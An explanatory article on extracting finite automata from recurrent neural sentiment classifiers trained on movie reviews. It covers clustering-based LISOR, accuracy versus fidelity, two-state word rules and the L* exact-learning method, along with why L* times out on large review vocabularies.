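# Automaton extraction as an explanation of sentiment classifiers trained on movie reviews

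## What does it mean to explain a review classifier with an automaton?

Automaton extraction is a method for explaining a trained neural network. A researcher builds a much simpler machine whose outputs match the network's as closely as possible, then studies that machine. Here the network is a sentiment classifier, which labels a film review positive or negative. The simpler machine is a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states, often very few, and a rule for each word that determines the next state. Computer scientists began extracting automata from neural networks around 1990, at first from networks that classified strings of 0s and 1s. By 2018 they had turned to networks that classify reviews.

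Nobody can follow a neural network's arithmetic by eye, but a person can read a diagram of an automaton with two states and a few transitions in a minute. It is harder to tell whether the automaton accurately describes the network.

### The reviews

One of the two collections of film reviews that recur in this work is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which most papers call IMDB after the Internet Movie Database. It holds 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, with labels based on the reviewers' own scores. According to Papers with Code's *IMDb Movie Reviews*, no film contributes more than 30 reviews, and a score of 4 or less out of 10 counts as negative and a score of 7 or more as positive. The dataset therefore leaves out lukewarm reviews, which probably makes the task easier than classifying the full range of reviews on a film site.

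RTMR, which goes back to a 2005 paper by Pang and Lee, consists of single sentences from reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* lists 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences. According to Wolfram Data Repository's *Sample Data*, the labels follow Rotten Tomatoes' "Fresh" or "Rotten" rating. A sentence's words therefore may not justify its label.

An automaton takes about eleven times as many steps through an IMDB review as through an RTMR sentence. The IMDB training half is 33.4 million bytes in the copy that Hugging Face distributes, or about 1,340 characters a review. RTMR is 1.28 million bytes, or about 120 characters a sentence. At five or six characters per word, including spaces, an IMDB review has about 220 to 270 words and an RTMR sentence has 20 to 24. These lengths are estimates from file sizes, not published averages.

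### How a recurrent network reads them

A recurrent network (RNN) goes through a review from the first word to the last and updates a vector of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. The words have to become vectors too. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, used 300 numbers per word and a hidden state of only ten. If x_t is the vector for word number t, and h_t the hidden state after that word, then

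h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

The function f is the same at every step. In the simplest design, it multiplies the old state and the new word by a matrix W of learned weights, adds a learned vector b, and uses tanh to map each resulting number to between −1 and 1: h_t = tanh(W[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b). Training adjusts W and b so that the labels are correct as often as possible.

After the last word, a small classifier turns the final hidden state into a probability for each label, and the network outputs the more likely label. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers in which only this last output counts. Information from the opening words can therefore affect the label only if it remains in the hidden state through every later update.

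The simple design is difficult to train on long texts because the error signal tends to fade or explode as it passes back through many steps. Later designs add gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state is kept and how much new information is added. The minimal gated unit (MGU) has one gate, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) has three. An LSTM also carries a second memory vector, the cell state, whose values have no fixed range. If the cell state is counted as part of the state, all these designs still compute the next state from the current state and the next word, which is the property extraction relies on.

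Transformers, which now do most text classification, relate the words of a text to one another directly instead of compressing everything read so far into one vector of fixed size, as recurrent classifiers do. Recurrent classifiers remain worth studying because they closely resemble automata, and because a network with ten hidden units is small enough to examine in full. Their memory also stays the same size however long the text gets, which keeps recurrence attractive to designers of newer models.

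### The automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) follows the same outline with a short list of states in place of the vector. It consists of five things, which Hou and Zhou write as ⟨Σ, Q, S, F, δ⟩:

- Σ, the alphabet, is the set of symbols that the automaton can read. For reviews it is usually the vocabulary, so each "symbol" is a whole word.
- Q is a finite set of states.
- S is the start state, one of the states in Q.
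- F is the set of accepting states, some of the states in Q.
- δ, the transition function, takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state.

The automaton accepts a text if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. For reviews, acceptance means "positive".

An invented example automaton has two states, A and B, and an alphabet of three words. A is the start state, and B is the only accepting state. The table gives the transition function δ.

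| Current state | "wonderful" | "dull" | "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | A | A |
| B (accepting) | B | A | B |

The review "dull but wonderful" starts in state A, stays there for "dull" and "but", and moves to B on "wonderful", so it is labelled positive. "Wonderful but dull" moves to B on the first word, stays there for "but", and returns to A on "dull", so it is labelled negative. The same three words get opposite labels because the state records only whether the latest opinion word was positive or negative. A real vocabulary changes only the width of the table, but makes it much wider, with 10,000 entries for two states and 5,000 words.

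A common variant of the DFA, the probabilistic finite automaton (PFA), has a probability for each possible next state instead of a single next state. For example, "wonderful" might move the machine from A to B nine times in ten and otherwise leave it in A. A PFA can therefore give a review a probability of being positive, which, as Dong and colleagues point out, is closer to a network's output than the DFA's yes or no.

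A weighted finite automaton (WFA) gives each word w a square matrix M_w of real-valued weights. It scores a text by multiplying a starting vector α by the matrices of the text's words in order, then by a final vector β: α M_{w1} M_{w2} … M_{wn} β. A DFA is the special case in which each row of each matrix has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, α marks the start state, and β marks the accepting states.

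### Why a few states might be enough

Ten real numbers can take infinitely many values, so it is not obvious that two states, or even twenty, could replace them. Idealised recurrent networks can compute anything a digital computer can, which no finite automaton can do. But if texts have a maximum length and the vocabulary is finite, some DFA will reproduce any classifier exactly, if only by keeping a separate state for every possible sequence of opening words. These results do little to settle whether a small DFA can come close in practice.

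Hou and Zhou give an intuitive reason why the network's hidden states might cluster, which is that reviews that begin in similar ways should leave the network in similar states. We can also infer that training does not reward a two-label classifier for distinguishing between openings that affect the label in the same way.

The first evidence came from very small networks. Jacobsson's 2006 thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, traces it to 1989 and 1990, when several researchers trained networks on strings generated by a small automaton. They grouped the networks' hidden states by similarity, and the groups seemed to correspond to the automaton's states. The groups alone did not show how a network moves from one to another. In 1991, Giles and colleagues also recorded these transitions, which let them extract complete automata.

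Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with four state neurons to accept only strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. When they plotted the hidden states for each pair of neurons, the points formed groups, which they took to be the states of the automaton that the network had learned. To find these groups, they cut each neuron's range into q equal intervals, which divides the space of N neurons into q^N boxes, and explored the boxes from the network's initial state one symbol at a time. With q = 2, ten neurons make 1,024 boxes and a hundred neurons make more than 10^30. The network visits only a small part of them, but most later work has preferred clustering methods such as k-means, in which the researcher chooses the number of clusters beforehand.

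Despite such differences, most methods share a recipe, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, follow in its usual form. They run the trained network on many texts, collect the hidden state after every symbol and cluster the results. They then count how often each symbol takes the network from one cluster to another, keep the most frequent destination for each pair of cluster and symbol, and discard the rest. Finally they draw the machine and merge any states that turn out to be equivalent. (There is another family of methods, exact learning, that ignores the clusters and reconstructs an automaton from the network's answers to chosen inputs.)

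A sentence from RTMR illustrates the first half of the recipe. Dong and colleagues removed common words from it, including "not" and "but", which left "film rival live fine little amuse-bouche keep appetite whetted". With two clusters, numbered 0 and 1, the network's path through these nine words was 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Such a path is called a trace, whether it is written as hidden states or as clusters. The path switches from cluster 1 to cluster 0 at "fine", the first word of praise, and the network labelled the sentence positive.

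Clustering hidden states loses information. Jacobsson's example is a cluster that contains two hidden states, one of which leads to cluster B and the other to cluster C on the same input. The network is deterministic, but anyone who sees only the clusters will think that it moves at random. Kolen raised a related objection in 1994, that in some networks tiny differences between hidden states grow exponentially, so members of one cluster soon diverge. Wang and colleagues responded by starting their networks from random hidden states, and found that this made very little difference to the automata they extracted.

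That is only partly reassuring, because their networks had learned the Tomita grammars, seven standard rules for strings of 0s and 1s, each of which has a correct DFA with three to six states. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), Wang, Zhang and colleagues extended their work to LSTMs and GRUs, and extraction got worse for most networks as the grammars grew more complex. Length is also a problem. Omlin and Giles trained networks on 1,000 short strings and found that they misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols but 4.61% of strings of 100. They attributed the increase to internal states that grow less stable as the string gets longer.

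Reviews differ more fundamentally from all these test cases because no automaton generated them, and there may be no correct one to find. Jacobsson suspects that the early choice of problems biased researchers towards looking for automata inside networks. He also notes that some networks that had learned their task well had no clusters matching the expected states.

### Accuracy and fidelity

When researchers have no correct automaton to compare an extracted one with, they measure its accuracy, which is the share of texts it labels correctly, and its fidelity, which is the share it labels the same way as the network, whether or not the label is right.

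| | Both right | Only the network right | Only the automaton right | Both wrong | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First automaton | 70 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 75% | 85% |
| Second automaton | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 75% |

With only two labels, the network and the automaton agree whenever both are wrong, so those reviews count towards fidelity. The second automaton classifies reviews more accurately than the first, and even than the network, but it is worse at predicting the network's output. The first is therefore the better choice for explaining the network, although the second would be better for replacing it.

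On IMDB, Hou and Zhou found that the extracted automata had higher fidelity than accuracy for every type of network they tried. Their MGU networks reached an accuracy of 0.818. The two-state automata extracted from these networks with ordinary clustering averaged 0.701 in accuracy and 0.749 in fidelity, measured on the same 200 reviews used to build them. Any two reasonably good classifiers will often agree, even if their mistakes are independent. For this network and automaton, independent mistakes would produce agreement on about 63% of reviews (0.818 × 0.701 + 0.182 × 0.299, calculated from the published averages). The actual agreement was about 12 percentage points higher, so the automata share more of the network's errors than independence would predict, but they still label about one review in four differently.

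### What a reader may ask of an explanation

Hou and Zhou collect three definitions of interpretability from earlier writers. The first requires that a person can simulate the model, working through every step by hand in reasonable time. The second requires that a person can predict the model's result, and the third that a person can understand the cause of its decision. Hou and Zhou consider the three consistent because they think someone who can simulate or predict a model can also understand why it decides as it does.

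A person could plausibly simulate the automaton on an IMDB review, though tediously, by looking up some 220 to 270 entries in a table. A simple recurrent network of the size used in the experiments needs about 3,100 multiplications per word in its first layer alone (ten hidden units, each with 310 inputs). But being able to simulate the automaton does not amount to understanding the network. Someone who simulates the automaton perfectly can predict the network's label only as often as the two agree, which is the automaton's fidelity. Even perfect agreement on a set of reviews would not show what caused the network's labels.

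A network could add one point for every word of praise, subtract one for every word of blame, and call the review positive if the total is above zero. It would agree with the two-state automaton in the table of transitions above on every review with a single opinion word. But if a review contains "wonderful" twice and then "dull", the total is +1, so the network outputs "positive", while the automaton ends in A and outputs "negative". The two compute labels differently, and no fidelity score on reviews with one opinion word could have revealed this. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the network reaches its output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Telling a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one requires intervening on the network, for instance by altering a hidden state in the middle of a review and checking whether the label changes as the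 automaton implies it should.

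## How is a two-state automaton extracted, and what rules does it state?

LISOR (Learning with Interpretable Structure from gated RNN) is Hou and Zhou's version of the usual extraction method. They applied it to movie reviews with only two clusters. A two-state automaton has so few possible rules that a reader can list them all and check whether they resemble the way a review expresses an opinion.

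### From hidden states to rules

LISOR needs a trained network and a set of reviews, but not the reviews' labels. It records one hidden state per word, so 200 IMDB reviews of around 240 words each yield about 48,000 hidden states.

These recorded states probably leave out part of the network's memory. Hou and Zhou's networks had three layers of ten units, so they carried 30 numbers from one word to the next, or 60 in an LSTM, which also has cell states. The hidden states that Hou and Zhou plot have only ten numbers, presumably from the top layer, because the final classifier uses that layer. If the clustering uses the same ten numbers, it omits at least two thirds of the network's memory, and identical recorded states can lead to different next states.

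The next step is to group the hidden states by k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Hou and Zhou use a variant, k-means++, which tends to choose starting centres that lie far apart. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton. They also add a start state, because the network has no hidden state before the first word. The automaton leaves the start state on the first word and never returns, so "two-state" counts only the two states made from clusters.

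Hou and Zhou decide which states are accepting by giving the centre of each cluster to the network's classifier. If the classifier outputs "positive", the state is accepting. The centre is an average, so the network may never have produced that hidden state, and its label may not hold for every member of the cluster. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) describes another option for strings of 0s and 1s, in which each member of a cluster votes with the correct label of the string read so far. Half-read reviews have no correct labels, so their votes would have to come from the network's classifier.

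The method does not guarantee that one centre is positive and the other negative. If both had the same label, the automaton would give that label to every review. In Hou and Zhou's five runs with MGU networks, however, each run produced one accepting and one rejecting state.

LISOR determines the transitions by counting. For each word w, it builds a matrix N_w, where N_w(i, j) is the number of times the network moved from cluster i to cluster j on reading w. Suppose, with invented counts, that cluster 0 is negative, cluster 1 is positive, and "wonderful" occurs 40 times after the first word of a review.

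| Cluster before "wonderful" | Moves to 0 | Moves to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (negative) | 3 | 21 |
| 1 (positive) | 2 | 14 |

LISOR keeps the largest number in each row:

δ(i, w) = the j for which N_w(i, j) is largest

Both rows have their largest number in the second column, so "wonderful" leads to state 1 from either state. The automaton leaves out the other five moves, which are one-eighth of the total.

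A much less regular word can get an equally definite rule. If "film" occurs 200 times, with rows (55, 45) and (40, 60), the largest numbers in the rows are 55 and 60. The rule is therefore that "film" leaves the state unchanged, although the network did something else 85 times. The finished automaton doesn't show that "film" follows its rule less consistently than "wonderful" does.

Rare words have the opposite problem. A word that occurs once has a single 1 in its matrix, so the one transition observed becomes a fixed rule. Its other row is empty, so the formula does not determine the next state from the other state. Later methods had to fill this gap. About half of the different words in an English sample this small usually occur only once.

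### Four things a word can do

In a two-state automaton, a word's rule gives the next state for each state the automaton may be in. Each next state can be either of the two, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible rules.

| From negative | From positive | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|
| negative | positive | keeps the state |
| positive | positive | sets it to positive |
| negative | negative | sets it to negative |
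| positive | negative | swaps it |

These rules are standard types in automata theory. Knorozova and Ronca (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, call a rule that keeps every state an identity and a rule that sends all states to one state a reset. A swap is a permutation because it only rearranges the states. A two-state machine with the identity and both resets but no swap is called a flip-flop, after the digital circuit that stores one bit.

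If no word swaps the state, the last word that sets it determines the review's label, because every later word keeps that state. Earlier words have no effect. If no word sets the state, the label depends on where the first word took the automaton from the start state.

A two-state automaton could read the short review "Confusing plot, mediocre acting, horrible jokes, but wonderful costumes" using three rules: words of praise set the state to positive, words of blame set it to negative, and all other words leave it unchanged.

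| Word | Rule | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| confusing | sets to negative | negative |
| plot | keeps | negative |
| mediocre | sets to negative | negative |
| acting | keeps | negative |
| horrible | sets to negative | negative |
| jokes | keeps | negative |
| but | keeps | negative |
| wonderful | sets to positive | positive |
| costumes | keeps | positive |

The automaton labels the review positive because the compliment about the costumes comes last. If the reviewer had mentioned the costumes first, the label would be negative. A classifier that kept a running total would count three complaints and one compliment in either order. The automaton's rule may still work fairly often, because many reviewers end with their verdict.

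Recurrent networks can learn such a rule. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained networks on strings of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read one back. The correct answer to a read instruction is the most recently written bit, however many ignored bits lie in between. A one-layer LSTM learned this without error in all 100 training runs. A network could therefore learn to classify a review by its last opinion word, but this result is not evidence that training on reviews produces such a network.

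Swaps make the machine slightly more capable, because the label then depends on both the last setting word and whether an odd or even number of swaps follow it. Treating "not" as a swap would often fail to capture negation, because in English "not" usually comes before the word it negates. In "not wonderful", "not" swaps the state, and "wonderful" then sets it to positive.

No other choice of rules lets a two-state automaton read "not wonderful" as negative without misreading "wonderful" elsewhere. After reading "not", the automaton must be in one of its two states. For "not wonderful" to come out negative, "wonderful" must lead from that state to negative, and it will then do so whenever the automaton is in that state, even without a "not". A third state, entered only on "not", would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

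### The IMDB experiment

Hou and Zhou trained their networks on 2,000 randomly chosen IMDB reviews, less than a tenth of the dataset's training half. For each of the four designs, from the simple RNN to the LSTM, they trained five networks from different random starting weights and extracted one automaton from each.

The researchers built and scored each automaton on the same 200 test reviews so that no word in the test would be new to it. They call this setup transductive. The automaton can't memorise the true labels, which aren't used to build it, but it can memorise the network's state transitions. If a word occurs only once in the 200 reviews, its rule records exactly what the network did there, and the automaton is then tested on that same transition. Fidelity would therefore probably be lower on new reviews.

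Hou and Zhou used two forms of the method. LISOR-k clusters the hidden states as they are, and LISOR-x also considers which review each word comes from and its position in that review. For both forms, they report the average accuracy of the five automata and the accuracy of a majority vote among them.

| Network | Gates | LISOR-k, average | LISOR-k, vote | LISOR-x, average | LISOR-x, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
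| Simple RNN | 0 | 0.604 | 0.635 | 0.592 | 0.615 |
| MGU | 1 | 0.701 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.850 |
| GRU | 2 | 0.662 | 0.660 | 0.699 | 0.780 |
| LSTM | 3 | 0.669 | 0.750 | 0.669 | 0.755 |

Fidelity varied much less than accuracy, staying between about 0.72 and 0.78 for all four designs. The automata from simple RNNs classified only about 60% of reviews correctly, yet agreed with their networks on at least 72%. This suggests that the networks made many of the same mistakes. When Dong and colleagues later re-ran the method as a baseline on IMDB reviews of at most 50 words, fidelity was only 62%.

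Hou and Zhou chose two clusters by trial and error. They tried every number from 2 to 20 and found that accuracy was better with fewer clusters. They had expected that enough clusters would bring the automaton close to the network, since an automaton with one cluster per hidden state could reproduce every transition the network makes.

A likely reason is that the data are spread too thinly. The 200 reviews contain perhaps 8,000 different words, a guess based on typical English text. Two clusters would then give 16,000 pairs of word and state, with an average of three observations each. Twenty clusters would give 160,000 pairs with an average of 0.3, so most rules would rest on one observation or none.

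Two clusters may therefore reflect the amount of data more than the structure of the network. The clearest evidence on how many clusters a network needs comes from tasks where the correct automaton is known. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 59 artificial languages, each defined by an automaton, and checked whether each cluster of hidden states matched a single automaton state. K-means did well only with at least four times as many clusters as automaton states. With eight times as many, the match was perfect in 58% of 1,350 networks.

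Muškardin and colleagues describe Hou and Zhou's two clusters as a coarse abstraction. If review classifiers behave like the networks they tested, two clusters merge hidden states that the classifier treats differently. But their tests used only artificial languages, so this may not hold for movie reviews.

### The word classes

A diagram of a two-state automaton that reads thousands of words would have thousands of arrows. Hou and Zhou merge all the arrows that share a start state and an end state, and call the words on the merged arrow a word class. They list words from the class that leads from state 0 to state 1 for four of their five MGU automata.

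The cluster numbering is arbitrary. State 1 is positive in automata 1 and 5 but negative in automata 2 and 3, so an arrow into state 1 means a change to positive in the first pair and a change to negative in the second.

| Change of state | Words that fit | Words that do not |
|---|---|---|
| negative to positive (automata 1 and 5) | wonderful, spectacular, excellent, recommend, flawless | downbeat, wicked, painful, convicted, annoyingly |
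| positive to negative (automata 2 and 3) | dullest, confusing, horrible, boring, waste | merry, advance, deeper, romancing |

For automata 1 and 5, Hou and Zhou sort 114 of the listed words as positive and 18 as negative. This is good evidence that the boundary between the clusters is related to sentiment, because neither the clustering nor the counting uses the meanings of words, and random sorting would be unlikely to put so many words of praise on one arrow. The lists are probably only a selection, though, since an automaton also needs rules for words like "the" and "of", and hardly any such words appear.

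The misplaced words have at least two plausible explanations. "Convicted", "jailed", "steals" and "corruption" describe a film's plot rather than the reviewer's opinion of it, and people do praise crime films. "Downbeat" and "merry" are rare enough that they may have occurred only once or twice in 200 reviews. If so, their rules show where the network happened to cross the boundary between clusters, and the words just before them may have moved it most of the way to that boundary.

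The two automata also differ a great deal. Only 19 of the 132 words appear in the lists for both automaton 1 and automaton 5. "Wonderful" and "excellent" are listed for automaton 1 alone. If the lists are complete for words like these, then "wonderful" does not take automaton 5 from negative to positive. Hou and Zhou see the differences as a reason to combine several automata, since each covers only some of the emotional vocabulary. But the two networks had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights, so a word's rule in one automaton may be weak evidence of how similar networks treat that word.

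The lists also show only half of each rule. They show that "wonderful" takes automaton 1 from negative to positive, but not what it does when the state is already positive. If the state stays positive, "wonderful" is a setting word, as one would expect. If the state changes to negative, "wonderful" is a swap, and a second "wonderful" would cancel the first. Without the other half of the rules, it is unclear whether the last setting word decides a review in these automata or whether swaps also affect the result.

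### Can an automaton be more accurate than its network?

An automaton is more accurate than the network it comes from if it is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. Hou and Zhou's claim that it cannot be more accurate is therefore wrong as a general rule.

For single MGU automata, the claim holds on average. In the published figures, automata made with ordinary clustering disagreed with their networks on 25.1% of reviews and were 11.7 percentage points less accurate, so only the network was right on 18.4% of reviews and only the automaton on 6.7%. In a set of 200 reviews, only the network would be right on about 37 and only the automaton on about 13.

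Muškardin and colleagues cite an exception in work by Wang and colleagues, who found that extracted rules classified longer strings more accurately than the networks they came from. This is plausible where a correct automaton exists, because replacing the network's drifting vector with a fixed state can prevent errors from building up.

Hou and Zhou's table also seems to contain exceptions. The vote among five MGU automata from LISOR-x scores 0.850, higher than the MGU networks' 0.818. The two votes among LSTM automata score 0.750 and 0.755, also higher than the LSTM networks' 0.720.

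These differences are too small to show that the automata are better. An accuracy of 0.850 on 200 reviews has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 0.025, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.90, which includes 0.818. The gap of 0.032 amounts to six or seven reviews. If Hou and Zhou measured the networks on the same 200 reviews, the uncertainty of the gap depends on how often the vote and the network disagree. If they disagree on 15% to 25% of reviews, the standard error of the gap is between 0.027 and 0.035, about as large as the gap.

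The comparison is also uneven because it compares a vote among five automata with the average of single networks. Voting usually helps when the models make different mistakes, and five networks might gain from it too. A fair test would compare a vote among five automata with a vote among the five networks they came from.

The vote also loses much of the appeal of a single automaton. A reader has to track five machines at once, whose states can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. If the machines have no swaps, the label depends on up to five different words, each the last setting word for one machine. The vote doesn't explain any particular network either, since each automaton comes from a different network.

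### Are fewer gates better?

Hou and Zhou also conclude that a recurrent network should have gates, but as few as possible, because automata from MGUs did best. On IMDB, the MGU networks were more accurate than the LSTM networks to begin with, so one would expect their automata to be more accurate too. The loss in accuracy from network to automaton is a better measure of how well extraction works, and by this measure the LSTM, which has three gates, does better. MGUs lose 0.117 with LISOR-k and 0.078 with LISOR-x, while LSTMs lose 0.051 with both.

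The other evidence comes from two artificial tasks. In one, the network had to recognise the string 0110 among all four-digit strings, and Hou and Zhou counted the clusters the automaton needed for perfect accuracy. On average, MGUs needed 6, simple RNNs 11, GRUs 11.2 and LSTMs 14.6, which fits Hou and Zhou's conclusion.

The second task was to detect three consecutive 0s in strings of any length. Four states are enough for a perfect automaton, but the extracted automata needed far more clusters to reach an accuracy of only 0.7. The averages were 13.6 for MGUs, 31.8 for LSTMs, 72.2 for simple RNNs and 159.4 for GRUs. Three of the five GRU runs did not reach 0.7 even with 200 clusters. MGUs again needed the fewest clusters, but LSTMs, which have the most gates, came second, so the results favour the MGU on these tasks but do not show that the number of gates is the reason.

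### The position numbers in LISOR-x

The highest accuracy in the IMDB experiment, 0.850, depends on LISOR-x, which adds word positions to the hidden states before clustering. Hou and Zhou reasoned that hidden states from the same review, especially from neighbouring words, should be similar, so they extend each hidden state with one extra number per review in the set. For word j of review i, the i-th extra number is j and the others are 0. With 200 reviews, k-means clusters vectors of 210 numbers, ten from the network and 200 for position.

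Taken literally, this formula should make the hidden states almost irrelevant. Hidden values lie between −1 and 1, so the squared distance between two hidden states of ten numbers is at most 10 × 2² = 40. For two words seven places apart in the same review, the position numbers add 7² = 49. For the hundredth words of two different reviews, they add 100² + 100² = 20,000.

With two clusters, k-means would then reduce the distances most by putting the later words of one very long review in one cluster and nearly everything else in the other. Almost every review would end in the same state and get the same label, so accuracy would be close to 50%. Hou and Zhou report far higher accuracies for MGUs, GRUs and LSTMs. They may have scaled the position numbers down or cut the reviews short, or the program may differ from the formula in some other way. They do not report such a step, and all of this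 is inferred from the formula. The released code can't confirm it, because Hou's download page for the method, *LISOR*, has programs only for the two artificial tasks. The program for reviews is left out because of the size of the word-vector data.

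## Why do methods that recover exact automata fail on reviews?

Hou and Zhou had to choose the number of clusters before extraction, and their automata classified about a quarter of the reviews differently from the networks. Exact learning avoids that choice by building an automaton from the network's labels for texts that the algorithm makes up, adding a state only when the labels require one. It often recovers the correct automaton within seconds on strings of 0s and 1s, but it has run out of time on reviews, largely because they contain so many different words.

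### How L* builds an automaton

The standard exact-learning algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It sends two kinds of query to a teacher, or oracle. In a membership query, it requests the label of one text. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete automaton, and the teacher must either confirm that the automaton labels every possible text correctly or supply a counterexample, a text that the automaton labels wrongly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent network as the teacher, to their knowledge for the first time.

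L* records labels in an observation table, with a row for each opening of a text and a column for each ending. Each cell holds the label of the opening and ending joined together, and openings with identical rows share a state. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) explains the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which justifies this method. Two openings are equivalent if adding the same ending to both always produces texts with the same label. A DFA can reproduce the labels if and only if the equivalent openings form a finite number of groups, and the smallest such DFA has one state per group. L* can try only a limited number of endings, so it starts with few groups and splits them when a new ending reveals a difference.

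Suppose a classifier's vocabulary is "wonderful", "dull" and "not". It labels a text positive if the last word is "wonderful" and negative if it is "dull", but reverses the label if the word before that is "not". It labels empty texts and texts that end in "not" as negative.

L* starts with the empty text, which is negative, and tries each word after it. "Dull" and "not" are also negative, but "wonderful" is positive, so L* adds a second state. It then tries each word after "wonderful" and finds no more states. After seven membership queries, it proposes a two-state automaton in which "not" has the same effect as "dull". The teacher returns the counterexample "not wonderful", which this automaton wrongly labels positive. L* adds "wonderful" to its endings, and the table now separates "not" from the empty opening.

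| Opening | With no ending | With the ending "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | negative | positive |
| "wonderful" | positive | positive |
| "not" | negative | negative |

L* therefore gives "not" its own state, the third state needed to read "not wonderful" correctly. The next automaton it proposes is correct for every text. Nobody had to specify three states in advance, but L* would have stopped at two without the counterexample.

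### Where the counterexamples come from

A network can label any text, but those labels cannot confirm that an automaton matches it on every text. If the two nearly agree, finding a text on which they differ may take a long time with random sampling. Weiss and colleagues instead use the network's hidden states to guide the search.

They divide the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region that contains everything. They then explore the network from its initial state, one symbol at a time, and follow the same symbols through the automaton that L* has proposed. Two kinds of conflict can interrupt the search:

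- The network and the automaton label the text read so far differently. That text is a counterexample.
- The search returns to a region it has already visited, but with the automaton in a different state. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits its table, so some ending must get different labels from the two states. Weiss and colleagues attach this ending to both texts and run them through the network. If the automaton is wrong about either text, they have a counterexample. If it is right about both, the region contains hidden states that behave differently, and they split it.

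The method splits a region by fitting a support vector machine, a standard way to draw a boundary between groups of points. This adds only one region. With so few regions, the search could accept a wrong automaton too early, so the first split instead cuts the space along ten dimensions, which gives up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. The method also uses the hidden states from every layer of the network, whereas LISOR probably clusters only those from the top layer.

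Weiss and colleagues accept the automaton if the search finishes without a conflict, although this does not prove that it matches the network. The counterexamples are more certain because the network has labelled each one. Every state of the final automaton therefore reflects a real difference in how the network labels texts, whereas a k-means cluster might not.

### What the method recovers

Weiss and colleagues tested the method only on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. For the seven Tomita grammars, it recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on small, randomly generated automata, and the method recovered the exact automaton used for training in 36 cases.

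Even in these experiments, extraction worked less well with larger alphabets. With three symbols and five-state automata, it took between 1.7 and 11.8 seconds on average, depending on the type and size of the network. With five symbols and automata of the same size, 10 of 18 extractions reached the 30-second limit. Some of the unfinished automata had more than 100 states when five would have been enough, although they still matched their networks on more than 99% of test strings.

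In a harder test, the network had to accept strings of letters and parentheses if the parentheses balanced. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting. L* added one level of nesting to its automaton with each counterexample, up to a depth of eight, and the automata agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With random sampling in place of the guided search, L* reached a depth of only two or three. Clustering with k-means did not reproduce the rule to any depth, even with 100 clusters.

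The search also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, L* had built a 134-state automaton from this network, but the automaton's accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned.

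The email network is relevant to reviews because L* makes no allowance for noise. If a network follows a simple rule with scattered exceptions, L* searches for an automaton that reproduces the exceptions too, and each may require new states. The review classifiers that Dong and colleagues trained on RTMR label only about 77% of test sentences correctly, and they may not follow a simple rule at all.

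### The cost of a large vocabulary

For every state, L* has to test each word in the alphabet as the next word, followed by each ending in the table. With a modest 10 states and 10 endings, this takes 100 membership queries for every word in the alphabet.

| Task | Symbols | Queries for one-symbol extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars | 2 | 200 |
| Balanced parentheses | 28 | 2,800 |
| RTMR | 20,995 | 2,099,500 |

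Modern hardware could probably answer the 2.1 million queries for RTMR in 400 seconds by labeling about 5,250 short texts per second in large batches. But each new state or ending adds another 209,950 queries. The search for counterexamples also tries every word from every region it reaches. If it reached all 1,024 regions, that would take about 21.5 million further steps through the network.

Most of these texts would also be nonsense. L* has to try "amuse-bouche" after every opening and before every ending, although the word hardly ever occurs in a review. Training does little to make the network treat such combinations consistently, so some of the states L* adds may describe the network's behaviour on texts that nobody would write. Clustering methods avoid this because they record only transitions that occur in real reviews.

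Dong and colleagues ran the method of Weiss and colleagues on both review datasets, with the 400-second limit that Weiss and colleagues had used for their harder languages. It timed out on both datasets, for both LSTMs and GRUs. On the formal languages in the same comparison, its fidelity was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than that of Dong and colleagues' own probabilistic automata, so the failure is specific to the reviews. Dong and colleagues give no score for any automaton that L* had produced before time ran out, so the comparison does not show how good a partial result would have been.

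Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the vocabulary, which they give as 20,995 words for RTMR and 388,441 for IMDB. The IMDB figure cannot be right for the reviews they used, because they kept only 4,663 reviews of at most 50 words each, or at most 233,150 words in total. They may have counted the vocabulary of the full dataset. If L* had to use that larger vocabulary, the IMDB test was harder than necessary, but the timeout on RTMR is unaffected.

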